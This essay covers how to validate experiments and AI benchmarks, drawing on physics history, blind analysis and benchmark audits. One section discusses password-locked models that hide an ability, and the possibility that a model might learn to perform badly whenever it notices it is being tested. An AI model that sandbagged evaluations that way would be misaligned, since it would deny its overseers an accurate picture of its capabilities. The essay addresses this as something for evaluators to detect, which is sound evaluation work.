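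With so little tritium, the experiment was sensitive only to masses of around 6 electronvolts. Earlier experiments had already reached about 2, so this one couldn't find anything new, and it was a good time to look for faults. The team set the neutrino mass to zero in its analysis and ran checks that didn't require knowing the real value. The source was stable to 0.1% over several hours. Two groups using separate software got results within 4% of each other. The result was the same whether the team scanned the energies upwards, downwards or in random order.

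These checks are incomplete, though, because KATRIN aims for a sensitivity of 0.2 electronvolts, and an apparatus that works at 6 might still have faults that only matter at 0.2. When the team began its first real measurement, the rate of background events was still above the design limit.

Boyd also concedes that every check relies on something established earlier. Following the philosopher Uljana Feest, she separates two problems that Collins treats as one. The first is circularity within a single experiment, where researchers use the result to judge the detector and the detector to judge the result. Calibrating the detector with an independent signal breaks this circle. The second is a regress of standards. A machinist checks a caliper against metal blocks of known size, but someone had to measure those blocks with another instrument, which also had to be checked.

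The kilogram was an extreme case from 1889 to 2019, when it was defined as the mass of one platinum-alloy cylinder kept in Paris. By that definition, the cylinder could not be wrong. But when metrologists compared the cylinder with other prototypes, they found that the masses had drifted relative to one another, and they came to suspect that the standard itself was changing.

The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that scientists can start with a standard they can't justify and improve on it. In his history of temperature, as Boyd recounts it, people first relied on their own sense of hot and cold. They came to trust thermoscopes, early devices for comparing temperatures, partly because the readings mostly agreed with that sense. People then used thermoscopes to find where the sense goes wrong. The later standard corrects the one that originally supported it, so the process doesn't just confirm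 its starting assumption.

Chang concedes more to Collins than Franklin does. He grants that the starting point has no foundation, and that different starting points might lead science in different directions, with no fact about which is best. Boyd worries that this lets relativism back in unless agreement with observation remains the deciding test. Her worry seems justified for measurement. Instruments can agree perfectly with one another and all be wrong, so an outside signal has to be able to disrupt their agreement.

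### When a clean check counts

Mayo (1994) argues in *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error* that we learn an error is absent only to the extent that a procedure with a high probability of detecting it, if it existed, did not detect it. She calls such a test severe. By this standard, a check supports an evaluation method only if it would probably have failed had the fault been present, so a team can run dozens of checks that are not severe and learn very little from them.

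Her example is the discovery in the early 1970s of neutral currents, a kind of neutrino interaction that produces no muon. One American group recorded 54 events without a muon and 56 with one. The main worry was that muons might leave at a wide angle and miss the detector, making ordinary events look like the new kind. So the group needed to know how often escaping muons alone would produce at least 54 apparently muon-free events. If they often would, the result gave no reason to rule them out as the explanation. The number of apparently muon-free events recorded was about six standard deviations above what escaping muons could explain. The calculation required assumptions about how muons escape, but none about whether neutral currents exist.

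OPERA's repeat run with short pulses, for example, was not a severe test for the loose cable. The more severe a check is, the more a clean result lowers the probability of a fault. In the earlier calculation, a clean check with a 50% chance of catching the fault lowered that probability from 69% to 53%. A clean check with a 95% chance would lower it to 10%. A check that can't catch the fault leaves the probability at 69%, however many times the team repeats the check.

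Collins's argument also keeps some force under this condition. A check is severe only with respect to a particular fault, so a determined critic can always suggest another fault. Knowing that a check would probably catch a fault also requires knowing how the fault behaves. Often the most direct way to find out is to plant a case with a known answer and see whether the method gets it right.

### LIGO's secret signal

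A known-answer test runs the whole method on a case whose correct result someone has established independently. One of the most thorough was done in gravitational-wave detection, the field Weber started. LIGO's two detectors, about 3,000 km apart in Washington State and Louisiana, each use laser light to compare the lengths of two 4 km arms. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how an actuator can physically move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. The false signal then goes through the control system and the analysis just as a real one would.

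Most of these injections were labelled in the data. For some periods, though, LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed to let a small team add unlabelled ones. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the analysts didn't know how many there would be, if any.

On 16 September 2010 a strong fake signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. Scientists on duty, who did not know it was fake, recognised it almost at once and alerted astronomers. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Over the next six months the collaborations looked for instrument faults that could explain it, found none, and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. An independent committee reviewed the work and voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011 Jay Marx of LIGO opened an envelope and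 told about 400 people, in the room or watching by video, that the signal was fake.

The exercise tested whether the collaborations would recognise a signal and accept it. It couldn't show how often they would mistake noise for a signal, which requires cases where any apparent detection is known to be false. The analysts made these by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's, as Weber had done by mistake with a four-hour offset. The shift was longer than a wave could take to travel between the detectors, so any coincidence that remained had to be accidental.

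Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, report that 100 such time shifts could show only that noise would produce an event as strong as the Big Dog less than once in 23 years. The team then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observing. Five accidental coincidences were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of one in 40,000 years. After allowing for the six categories of event in which the Big Dog could have appeared, the rate was about one in 7,000 years.

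All five accidental coincidences as strong as the Big Dog paired its own signal in one detector with chance noise in the other. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the event, no accidental coincidence was as strong. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says there is no right answer about whether to leave those seconds out. Removing them after seeing the result introduces bias, while keeping them treats what may be a real signal as noise. He advises doing the calculation both ways. The exercise forced the collaborations to settle their standard of evidence before a real discovery depended on it.

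When the organisers revealed what they had injected, the analysis appeared to have failed. The analysts had identified two black holes in Canis Major, but the injected signal was supposed to represent a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere. Within hours, as LIGO recounts, people traced the mismatch to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. The analysts had correctly described the signal they received. Anyone who runs a test with a known answer therefore has to be prepared for that answer to be wrong.

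An earlier injection had shown that the search could miss a signal. It happened to coincide with strong ground motion at the Louisiana site, and a routine rule for discarding noisy data removed it, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010). The analysts had planned to search the discarded data for strong candidates, but the organisers revealed the injection first, so nobody learned whether that step would have worked under real conditions.

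*Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, calls the secret Big Dog exercise extreme in the time and effort it took. But analysts who know that a signal is fake have little reason to argue about it for six months. Weinstein adds that not knowing gave everyone a reason to doubt whatever they already believed. The secrecy also made more work in September 2015, when LIGO recorded its first real wave and its members had to convince themselves that nobody had planted it. They checked the logbook and the channel that records injections. Evans (2015) pointed out that nobody could yet have made an injection in the normal way, because the necessary filters for the Louisiana detector didn't exist. He then considered ways a rogue insider might have done it.

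An injection tests everything that happens after the mirrors move, but not whether a real wave moves them as relativity predicts, or whether the analysts would notice a wave of a shape they hadn't thought of. LIGO warned after the exercise that the first real detection might look nothing like it. The 2015 wave turned out to come from two merging black holes, close to what the team had practised on. Collins makes the general point with a voltmeter, whose calibration assumes that an unknown voltage will act on it as the standard voltages did. Hardly anyone would question that assumption for a voltmeter, but in a disputed field the equivalent assumption may be exactly what people disagree about.

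### Known answers in AI evaluation

Unlike Weber's critics, AI evaluators can often make the thing they want to detect. They can write a correct answer, deliberately break a test item, or train a model to have a particular weakness.

The reference solutions that Anthropic recommends are the simplest check. They are good at exposing impossible items, but they can miss other faults. The grader that rejected "96.12" would have accepted a reference solution of "96.124991…". Whoever wrote the Terminal-Bench item with the unstated file location would naturally have saved the reference script where the automatic check looks. It would be better to have someone write the solution from the instructions alone, and to give the grader several correct answers in different forms. The grader should also be given some wrong answers, since a grader that accepts everything passes any test made only of correct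 answers.

It can take dozens of known cases to catch a fault in a grader. If a fault makes the grader reject a share *f* of correct answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen correct answers expose it is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 5% of correct answers, 20 cases have a 64% chance of catching it and 60 cases have a 95% chance. If someone picks only tidy, typical answers, the chance could be close to zero.

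When the grader is a language model, human marks can serve as the known answers, as NAAIMES recommends. This is Chang's method on a small scale. The team starts by trusting the grader because its marks match the human ones, then examines the cases where they differ and may well find that some of the human marks were wrong.

Elicitation is harder to test, because nobody knows how well an ordinary model could have done. One solution is to test it on a model with a deliberately hidden ability. Suppose one team trains a model to solve 70% of a set of tasks when the prompt contains a password, and only 10% otherwise. A second team, without the password, tries to get the best performance it can. If it reaches 68%, its methods recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. If it reaches only 25%, then low scores it gets from other models are weak evidence that those models are harmless.

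The second team should also receive some genuinely weak models, without being told which they are. Elicitation sometimes involves extra training, which could teach a model the skill instead of revealing it. If the same methods also raise a weak model to 68%, the first success is not evidence of a hidden ability. As with LIGO's injections, it helps if the team doesn't know whether any of the models has a hidden ability, because people who are sure there is something to find will search longer than usual.

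Human baselines use skilled people as the known case. If specialists attempt the items with the same instructions, tools and grader as the model, and all of them fail an item that should be routine for them, the item is probably broken. The conditions have to match because a person who can ask the organisers what a vague instruction means isn't testing the instruction the model gets. The check is much weaker for items at or beyond the limit of human skill, because experts would be expected to fail those even if the items were sound. Benchmarks for the strongest models increasingly need such items.

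The objection that Weber could have raised applies to all of these substitutes. A password-locked model hides its ability because someone trained it to, probably in a fairly simple way. The methods that unlock it might not work on a model that learned, without such training, to do badly whenever it noticed a test. A simulated replication of a real incident may also differ from it in some detail that the model responds to. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several kinds of lock, including ones designed to resist their usual methods. If elicitation succeeds on all of them, a critic who still doubts it should be able to say how the real case differs, and the evaluators can then try to build a model with that difference.

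## How checking only unwelcome results creates bias

A team that mostly checks the results it doesn't like can end up with biased results, even if its checks are sound and it corrects only real faults. This happens because the faults in its other results remain. Outcome-dependent checking means looking harder for errors when a result is unexpected or unwelcome. It doesn't require dishonesty, since it is reasonable to investigate surprising results first.

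### Correct fixes, biased averages

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 analyses and hopes for high scores. In 100 of them, a fault raises the score by 10 points, and in another 100, a fault lowers it by 10 points. Low scores are disappointing, so the developer checks them more carefully and catches 80% of the faults that lower scores but only 20% of those that raise them. Every correction is right, but 80 faults that raise scores and 20 that lower them remain, so the average score is (80 × 10 − 20 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.6 points too high.

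With no checks, the average would have been about right, because the upward and downward faults would have cancelled out. The checks still helped anyone who relies on a single score, because they halved the number of wrong scores. But for an average over 29 or more such analyses, skipping the checks would typically have given a more accurate result than checking only unwelcome scores, because averaging reduces the effect of random faults but not of a consistent bias. If the team had caught half of each kind of fault, it would have found the same 100 faults without creating bias.

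In general, if a share *q* of analyses contains a fault of size *s*, half of them in each direction, then

bias = *s* × (*q* / 2) × (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ is the chance of catching an unwelcome fault and *d*₂ is the chance of catching a welcome one. Better checking doesn't reduce the bias if the gap between the two catch rates stays the same.

### An experiment on job applicants

This gap is hard to measure in real research because nobody knows how many faults people missed. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, avoided this problem by planting a fault. They ran a randomised experiment within a World Bank recruitment process for research positions, in two rounds in 2024 and 2025. The sample was 1,036 applicants who started a data-analysis task and agreed to share their data.

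Applicants first saw results from six real trials of teaching tailored to pupils' level, all positive. When asked to predict the effect in a new, hypothetical trial, more than 87% chose a figure in the same range. Applicants then received data for that trial from two states and estimated the effect in one state, then the other. As a trap, the data used a test score of 99 to mark a missing score. Applicants could learn this from the file describing the data, but anyone who overlooked it would treat those pupils as having scored 99.

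With the 99s removed, the effect was about zero in both states. For applicants who left them in, the result depended on random assignment. The treatment group would get a surprising negative effect in the first state (about −0.16 standard deviations) and an expected positive one in the second (about 0.15), and the control group would get these results in the opposite order. If surprise makes people look for mistakes, more of the treatment group than the control group should have noticed the 99s in the first state. Applicants could revise their answers at the end, and the recruiters used only the revised answers, so neither group had an unfair advantage in getting the job.

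The main analysis used the 807 applicants who had already shown that they could run a regression, although the estimates cover 788. In the first state, 7.8% of the control group and 8.8% of the treatment group spotted the trap. The difference is 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 2.0, so the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point decrease to a 5-point increase. Ferman and Finamor had specified this comparison in advance, but on its own it is very weak evidence of any effect.

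They realised afterwards that the second state was informative too, since that was where the control group saw the unexpected result. Combining both comparisons gives a difference of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.7 and a two-sided p-value of 0.051. This is 18% of the 7.8% baseline, which is why they report that people are "almost 20% more likely" to detect an error that produces an unexpected result. The second comparison also assumes that people who react to a contradiction between the states do so equally often whichever result comes first. The combined estimate was also less convincing in the second round (0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.35) than in the first (1.7 points).

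The most striking finding is probably that about nine in ten people missed the trap in the first state, whether or not the result was surprising. With these catch rates, the bias in the 1,000-analysis example would be about 0.014 points instead of 0.6. The experiment somewhat supports the direction of the effect, but not a gap as large as the example's.

The findings also may not carry over to professionals checking their own work, because the participants were applicants taking a recruitment test and had no stake in whether the teaching programme worked. Researchers with months to spare and colleagues to consult would presumably catch more faults, but the gap might be much wider among those whose careers depend on the answer. Ferman and Finamor tested only unexpected results and conjecture that the same holds for unwelcome ones. The estimated effect was no smaller among better programmers,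 but those subgroups were too small to show whether skill reduces it.

Older evidence shows a bigger imbalance in a simpler task. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a 1978 review by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal of 21 studies in which people and machines had recorded the same responses. Among roughly 140,000 observations by more than 300 people, about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased observers would have split them evenly. However, that figure combines the errors people made with the errors they failed to notice.

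### Physicists who stopped looking

Checking only unwelcome results also affects when people stop checking. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow writes that physicists often compare a new result with theory and earlier experiments, and if it disagrees, look for a bug and probably find one. They then keep searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow argues that they should instead stop when they honestly believe no substantial bias remains, which may be much later.

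Suppose a model's true score is 50 but its developers expect 60. The evaluation pipeline has six faults worth 5 points each. Three raise the score and three lower it, so they cancel out and the first score is 50. The developers look for reasons why it is so low. They fix two of the faults that lower the score, it rises to 60, and they stop looking. Both fixes were correct, but the score is now 10 points too high. If the developers had fixed all six faults, the score would have been 50.

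Selective checking may have biased an experiment that Einstein and Wander de Haas carried out in 1915. They measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property they expected to be 1, and got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. As Jeng recounts, the physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of Einstein's result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may have corrected the errors that made g too high and left the ones that made it too low.

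The best-known story of this kind comes from Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. He thought physicists who got a number far above Millikan's searched for a reason to reject it, while those who got a number near it "didn't look so hard". He gave no figures, so the story is better as an explanation of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

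Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, compared historical measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the average that physicists accepted when each measurement was made and with the modern average. The measurements were closer to the averages of the time. Chi-squared, which measures disagreement, was 131 for those averages and 250 for the modern ones. It should be about 83 if the measurements scatter around the right value by as much as their error bars imply.

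Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and admit that they selected which quantities to examine. The effect could also arise without bias. If several laboratories used the same technique and it had an undiscovered flaw, their results would agree with one another and all be wrong.

Results can also agree suspiciously well. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, cites 14 measurements of the ratio between two particles' lifetimes that agreed so closely that random errors alone would produce such good agreement only 1.5% of the time. He draws no conclusion about any single measurement, and such evidence could hardly support one, because a pattern across many results doesn't show which researchers stopped looking for errors too early.

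### A welcome signal made of dust

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that they had found a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. They took it as the mark of gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. Many cosmologists had hoped for such a result, which would have strongly supported inflation, the theory that the universe began with a burst of extremely fast expansion. *The Observational Status of Cosmic Inflation after Planck* (2015) gives BICEP2's value for *r*, the standard measure of the strength of such waves, as about 0.16.

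Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. Astronomers can distinguish dust from gravitational waves by comparing several frequencies, because the brightness of dust changes differently with frequency, but BICEP2's map covered only 150 GHz. Within about two months, Flauger, Hill and Spergel had examined the available information about dust in that patch of sky. They concluded in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) that some of the signal might come from gravitational waves, but that dust could also explain all of it.

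New data from the Planck satellite made the second possibility look much more likely. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis of BICEP2* (2014) notes that the dust signal was about as strong as the entire signal BICEP2 had seen. The two teams then combined their data, and *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reports strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. *BICEP2 / Keck Array x* (2018), by the BICEP team itself, put *r* below 0.062 with 95% confidence. *Reanalysis of the BICEP2, Keck and Planck Data* (2017) argues that BICEP2's published noise level was too low by a factor of two, which may have been a second error in the original result's favor.

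Boyd blames BICEP2's mistake on a rushed analysis. OPERA's team spent months looking for an error that would explain its unwelcome neutrino result, but that one case can't show that BICEP2's team would have checked harder if it had disliked its answer. More checks of its own telescope wouldn't have exposed the dust anyway, because the team needed measurements at other frequencies. People have less reason to wait for such measurements when they welcome the result.

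### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis addresses this bias by hiding the result from people still making decisions about the analysis. In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured a property of the electron using a calculation that depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he didn't measure it until he was ready to publish, so he couldn't calculate his result before then.

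Modern experiments can do this in software. KTeV, which studied a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, used a hidden offset:

displayed value = ±1 × true value + *C*

A random-number generator chose both the sign and the constant *C*, and the team knew neither. For example, if the real result is 4, the hidden sign is minus and *C* is 9, the screen displays −4 + 9 = 5. If fixing a bug raises the real result to 6, the display changes to 3. The physicists can see how much the fix changed the result, but not whether it moved the result towards the value they expected. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating its errors, but it kept *C* hidden until a week before announcing the result.

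An offset doesn't help much when the result is a count of rare events, because people can examine each event and find an excuse to keep it or throw it out. A team can instead hide the signal region, the part of the data where any real events would appear. Physicists on Brookhaven's E791 experiment did this around 1990, while looking for a particle decay that standard theory didn't predict. They used the data outside the region to choose their selection rules. They opened the region only after fixing those rules, and found it empty. To use this method, a team must know in advance where a signal would be and estimate how many false events the region should contain without looking inside.

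Independent analysts are better at catching mistakes than at preventing bias, since two groups that know the expected answer may both stop checking when they reach it. Klein and Roodman suggest adding a different hidden offset to each group's results. When both groups have finished, they switch to a shared hidden offset so they can compare results and resolve any difference without seeing the true answer. The team measuring the muon's magnetism went further by having one group measure a frequency and another measure the magnetic field, so that neither could calculate the final answer alone.

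Once a team reveals the result, it may be obvious that the analysis was wrong. Klein and Roodman say that a team needn't publish an answer it knows is mistaken, even if it followed the blind procedure. They advise teams to plan for this and to state in the publication which changes they made after unblinding. If the closed region contains obvious false events because someone forgot a selection rule, the team can keep them and count them as background, or apply the missing rule and assess how this affects the statistics. It must not adjust the rules to remove particular events. A group in Irvine, California, that tested Newton's law of gravity improved its analysis after unblinding, but published the earlier result as well.

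At BABAR, another particle physics experiment, a wider group or an internal committee often reviews the analysis and must be satisfied with it before the analysts can unblind the result, according to Roodman. Because the reviewers don't know the result yet, they can't be more lenient when it is welcome.

### Is blinding worth the trouble?

Some physicists object that the evidence of bias is too weak to justify blinding, and that blinding makes systematic errors harder to find because an absurd result is often the best clue that something is wrong. OPERA's team kept looking for a fault because it knew its measurements showed neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early. Hiding part of the data can also conceal a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burton Richter, who worked on reducing background while looking for a decay he expected to be extremely rare. The decay was about a hundred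 times more common than the earlier limit, and the signal "could have been seen on the first day".

The critics are right that the histories of measured values are circumstantial evidence, but in at least one case blinding changed a result. William Fairbank's group reported electric charges on small metal spheres very close to plus and minus one-third of an electron's charge, as expected if the spheres carried free quarks. Other groups couldn't find such charges. Fairbank's group then repeated its calculations blind, with a random offset in the data. Jeng reports that the charges came out at 0.19 and 0.25, which fit no major theory.

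*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 published measurements. In particle physics, 2.4% of pairs of measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. When laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results, 12% of pairs disagreed by that much. People who know what result to expect may report results closer to it. But the laboratories were measuring very different things, from toxins to mass standards, and may have been worse at estimating their uncertainties.

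A blinded team can still use an absurd answer as a reason to look for faults, but only after unblinding, and it must report what it changed. Roodman goes too far in saying that agreement with earlier results contains "no real information" about whether a measurement is correct. If the earlier results are solid, disagreement with them makes a fault more likely and can be a good reason to look for one, although agreement doesn't justify ending the search.

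It is probably sensible for evaluators to blind whatever they easily can. For example, they could debug a grader while a script shuffles the models' names and adds a secret constant to every score. Transcripts would be harder to blind because, as Klein and Roodman admit, their techniques don't work when people have to inspect events one at a time. A reviewer could still read transcripts without seeing the grader's marks or the model's name, although some models would be easy to recognise. Blind analysis keeps people's expectations from affecting their choices, but it doesn't correct other errors, such as BICEP2's misjudgment of dust.

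### When to stop debugging

A stopping rule is the condition under which a team ends its checks and accepts a result. The rule in the 60-point example was "stop when the score looks right". A better rule is to list the checks before seeing the score and stop when all of them are done, whatever the score is.

The team also needs to decide what to do when a check fails. Barlow, in *Systematic Errors*, recommends steps that don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. The team should first look for a mistake in the check, then for one in the analysis. If it finds neither, it should consider whether it has overlooked a real effect, and ask colleagues. It should widen the error bars to cover the discrepancy only as a last resort. If a check passes, the team should do nothing and move on. Barlow adds that some failures are due to chance, since 20 checks will produce about one discrepancy of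 two standard deviations even if nothing is wrong.

A fixed list of checks shouldn't prevent extra checks on a surprising result, which are often worthwhile. But when an extra check finds a fault, the team should look for the same fault in results it has already accepted. For example, someone who fixes a grader after a disappointing score should also regrade the runs that scored well. Auditing only the benchmark items that a model failed breaks this rule, and repeating a test until it passes is a cruder form of the same mistake.

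Random audits can measure the bias that remains. Suppose the developer with 1,000 analyses picks 100 finished ones at random and checks them thoroughly enough to find every fault. It should find about eight upward faults and two downward ones. These numbers are small, but probably enough to show the direction of the bias.

### Which runs a team may discard

Leaving out data can bias a result as easily as fixing only some of its faults. Millikan, whose value for the electron's charge influenced later physicists in Feynman's story, had been selective himself. He measured the charge by timing tiny drops of oil as they fell and rose between two metal plates. In 1913 he published 58 drops and wrote that they were all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. His notebook shows otherwise. Allan Franklin found 49 other drops from after the date of the first published one, and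 tried to work out why Millikan had left them out. Boyd reviews his explanations:

| Drops | Franklin's explanation | Boyd's view |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Millikan didn't calculate the charge, probably because he had enough data | Puzzling, given how long each drop took to measure |
| 12 | They needed a further correction to the formula for air resistance | Needs more investigation |
| 5 | Too few reliable observations | Reasonable but debatable |
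| 2 | Equipment malfunction | Legitimate |
| 2 | No apparent reason, perhaps not needed | Puzzling |
| 5 | The charge didn't match his expectations | Not legitimate |
| 1 | The charge was about 40% too low | Egregious |

Millikan had liked the last drop so much that he wrote "Publish" beside it. Then he calculated the charge and wrote "Won't work".

Franklin is fairly forgiving of Millikan because the omissions hardly changed the result. When Franklin added 25 of the missing drops, the charge moved from 4.778 to 4.780 in the units Millikan used, within the error bars. Boyd thinks Franklin is too generous, and she is right. Millikan couldn't have known how later physics would turn out, and researchers who discard inconvenient data today don't know either. The omissions also made Millikan look more precise than he was. Leaving out the five drops that didn't match his expectations kept every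 drop within 0.5% of the average. Including them would have raised the largest difference to 2%.

Boyd contrasts this with the 1919 solar eclipse, when British astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of nearby stars by 1.74 arcseconds. Newton's theory implied 0.87. One telescope in Brazil gave 0.86, and the astronomers left it out. But at three o'clock on the morning after the eclipse, before anyone had measured a shift, one of them had written in his diary that the telescope's focus had changed and spoiled the images. If the historian Daniel Kennefick's account is right, the astronomers had a good reason to distrust those images before they knew which theory the images would support.

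A reason for discarding data can also be legitimate when it is found after the result. OPERA's loose cable was a legitimate reason because the muon timings confirmed the fault independently of the neutrinos. Most cases are less clear. Jeng observes that reasons for discarding data range from obviously reasonable to fraudulent, with no sharp line between them, and that in doubtful cases people's expectations may sway the decision without their noticing.

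Evaluators can limit this bias by applying any reason for discarding a run to all the runs. If they drop a low-scoring run because a server failed halfway through, they should search every run's logs for the same failure and drop every affected run, including those with high scores. They should also publish the result with and without the discarded runs. Millikan came close to this in 1911, when he reported leaving out his four slowest and four fastest drops, explained why such drops were hard to measure, and said that including them would barely change the answer. In his 1913 paper, he told readers that nothing was missing, so they had no chance to question his choices.

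## Finding faulty questions and graders in capability benchmarks

Removing a faulty question from a benchmark can change the score of every model that has taken it, so it needs at least as much care as discarding a run. An item audit reassesses a benchmark's questions and graders one at a time. Auditors who published results in 2026 found serious faults in roughly 30% to 40% of the items in several widely used benchmarks, and scores usually rose when they corrected the faults. The faults may have been lowering scores, but auditors also tend to examine the questions that models failed, and that alone would raise scores.

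### The steps of an audit

Reviewers rarely have time to read every item closely. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, has more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, according to Stanford AI Lab, and checking them takes specialists. Auditors therefore usually start with a quick filter, such as flagging every item that no model has ever passed or asking an AI model to look for faults in each one. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present an agent that inspects tasks for faults, such as hidden dependencies on the test environment, that they say human annotators can't reliably catch.

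A flag marks only a suspected fault, so people then review the item. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, five engineers judged each flagged task. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, they read the instructions, tests and reference solution and formed their own view before using the filter's analysis. This order matters because a reviewer who has just read a plausible argument that a task is broken will find it easier to agree.

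Reviewers can still miss many faulty tasks. BIRD tests whether models can turn plain-language questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks, 68 of which were wrong. BIRD's maintainers later reviewed the benchmark by hand too, but their November 2025 update changed only 21 of those 68.

Next, the maintainers correct the item or remove it. Correcting it preserves the benchmark's size and its mix of easy and hard questions, but takes more work and can introduce a new mistake. Removing it is quicker, but can make the benchmark easier if the items nobody can repair are the hardest.

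The maintainers then need new scores, and how they get them depends on the fault. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, found faults in two of its hardest problems in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one problem the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five models had solved it. For the other the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch needed new answers. It gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. Weaker models were not retested, though few of them would have solved it.

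Finally, the maintainers publish a new version and rescore older models on it. Epoch numbered the January fixes version 1.1.4. Two months earlier, it had moved to version 1.1.0 when it gave models ten times as many tokens. *Every benchmark is broken* recommends treating benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report a bug or submit a patch and nobody expects the first release to be free of faults.

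A benchmark's version number doesn't fully identify a score, though, because scores on the same version can differ between scaffolds. In benchmark results that Doroshenko collected, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one scaffold and 80.4% with another.

### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 7% to 42%

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Version 1 had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development. A model answers each problem by submitting a short program that returns an exact result. This is usually a large integer or a complicated expression, so a guess is very unlikely to be correct.

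When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively assumes that 10% are faulty.

Epoch needed the figure to work out what share of the problems current models could solve at all. It pooled 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. It estimated that repeating all those runs indefinitely would raise this to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond what current models could solve.

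On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had checked them. Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
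|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 problems, or 42%. That is well above the one-third flagged in May, so either the human reviewers found faults that the AI had missed, or the AI found more later. Epoch removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 but less than 2% of those in Tiers 1–3, which suggests that faults in the hardest problems were harder to fix.

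Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then new, took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Doroshenko lists the older GPT-5.4 Pro at 82% and 59%. Only 41 private problems remain in Tier 4, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points.

To compare Fable 5 fairly with older models, Epoch had to run the older models on version 2 as well. It did this for "a selection of notable models", according to its post, which Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces. For any model it didn't rerun, the only available score is on the faulty version.

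The correction also casts doubt on the October analysis. At that point, no run had solved 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. The changelog gives only totals, so it doesn't show how many of the unsolved problems were among them, but many may have been faulty rather than too hard.

Epoch picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and GPT-5 solved none. Epoch correctly took this as evidence that more tries wouldn't solve many more problems. But if 43% of the problems were faulty, the chance that all ten were sound was 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%, even if faults were no more common among unsolved problems than among the rest. Anthropic's rule is that a task is most often broken if a frontier model fails it on every one of many attempts. By that rule, having a mathematician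 check the ten problems would have been more useful than running GPT-5 on them another 1,000 times.

### Why the early estimate was so low

The first estimate was probably low mainly because reviewers missed most of the faults. If the true fault rate is *q* and reviewers catch a share *d* of the faults, they will find a rate of *q* × *d*. A true rate of 42% and a catch rate of one in six gives 7%. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because it reduces random error but not the share of faults that reviewers miss. An error rate from a manual review is therefore a lower bound, unless someone has planted faults to measure the share that reviewers catch.

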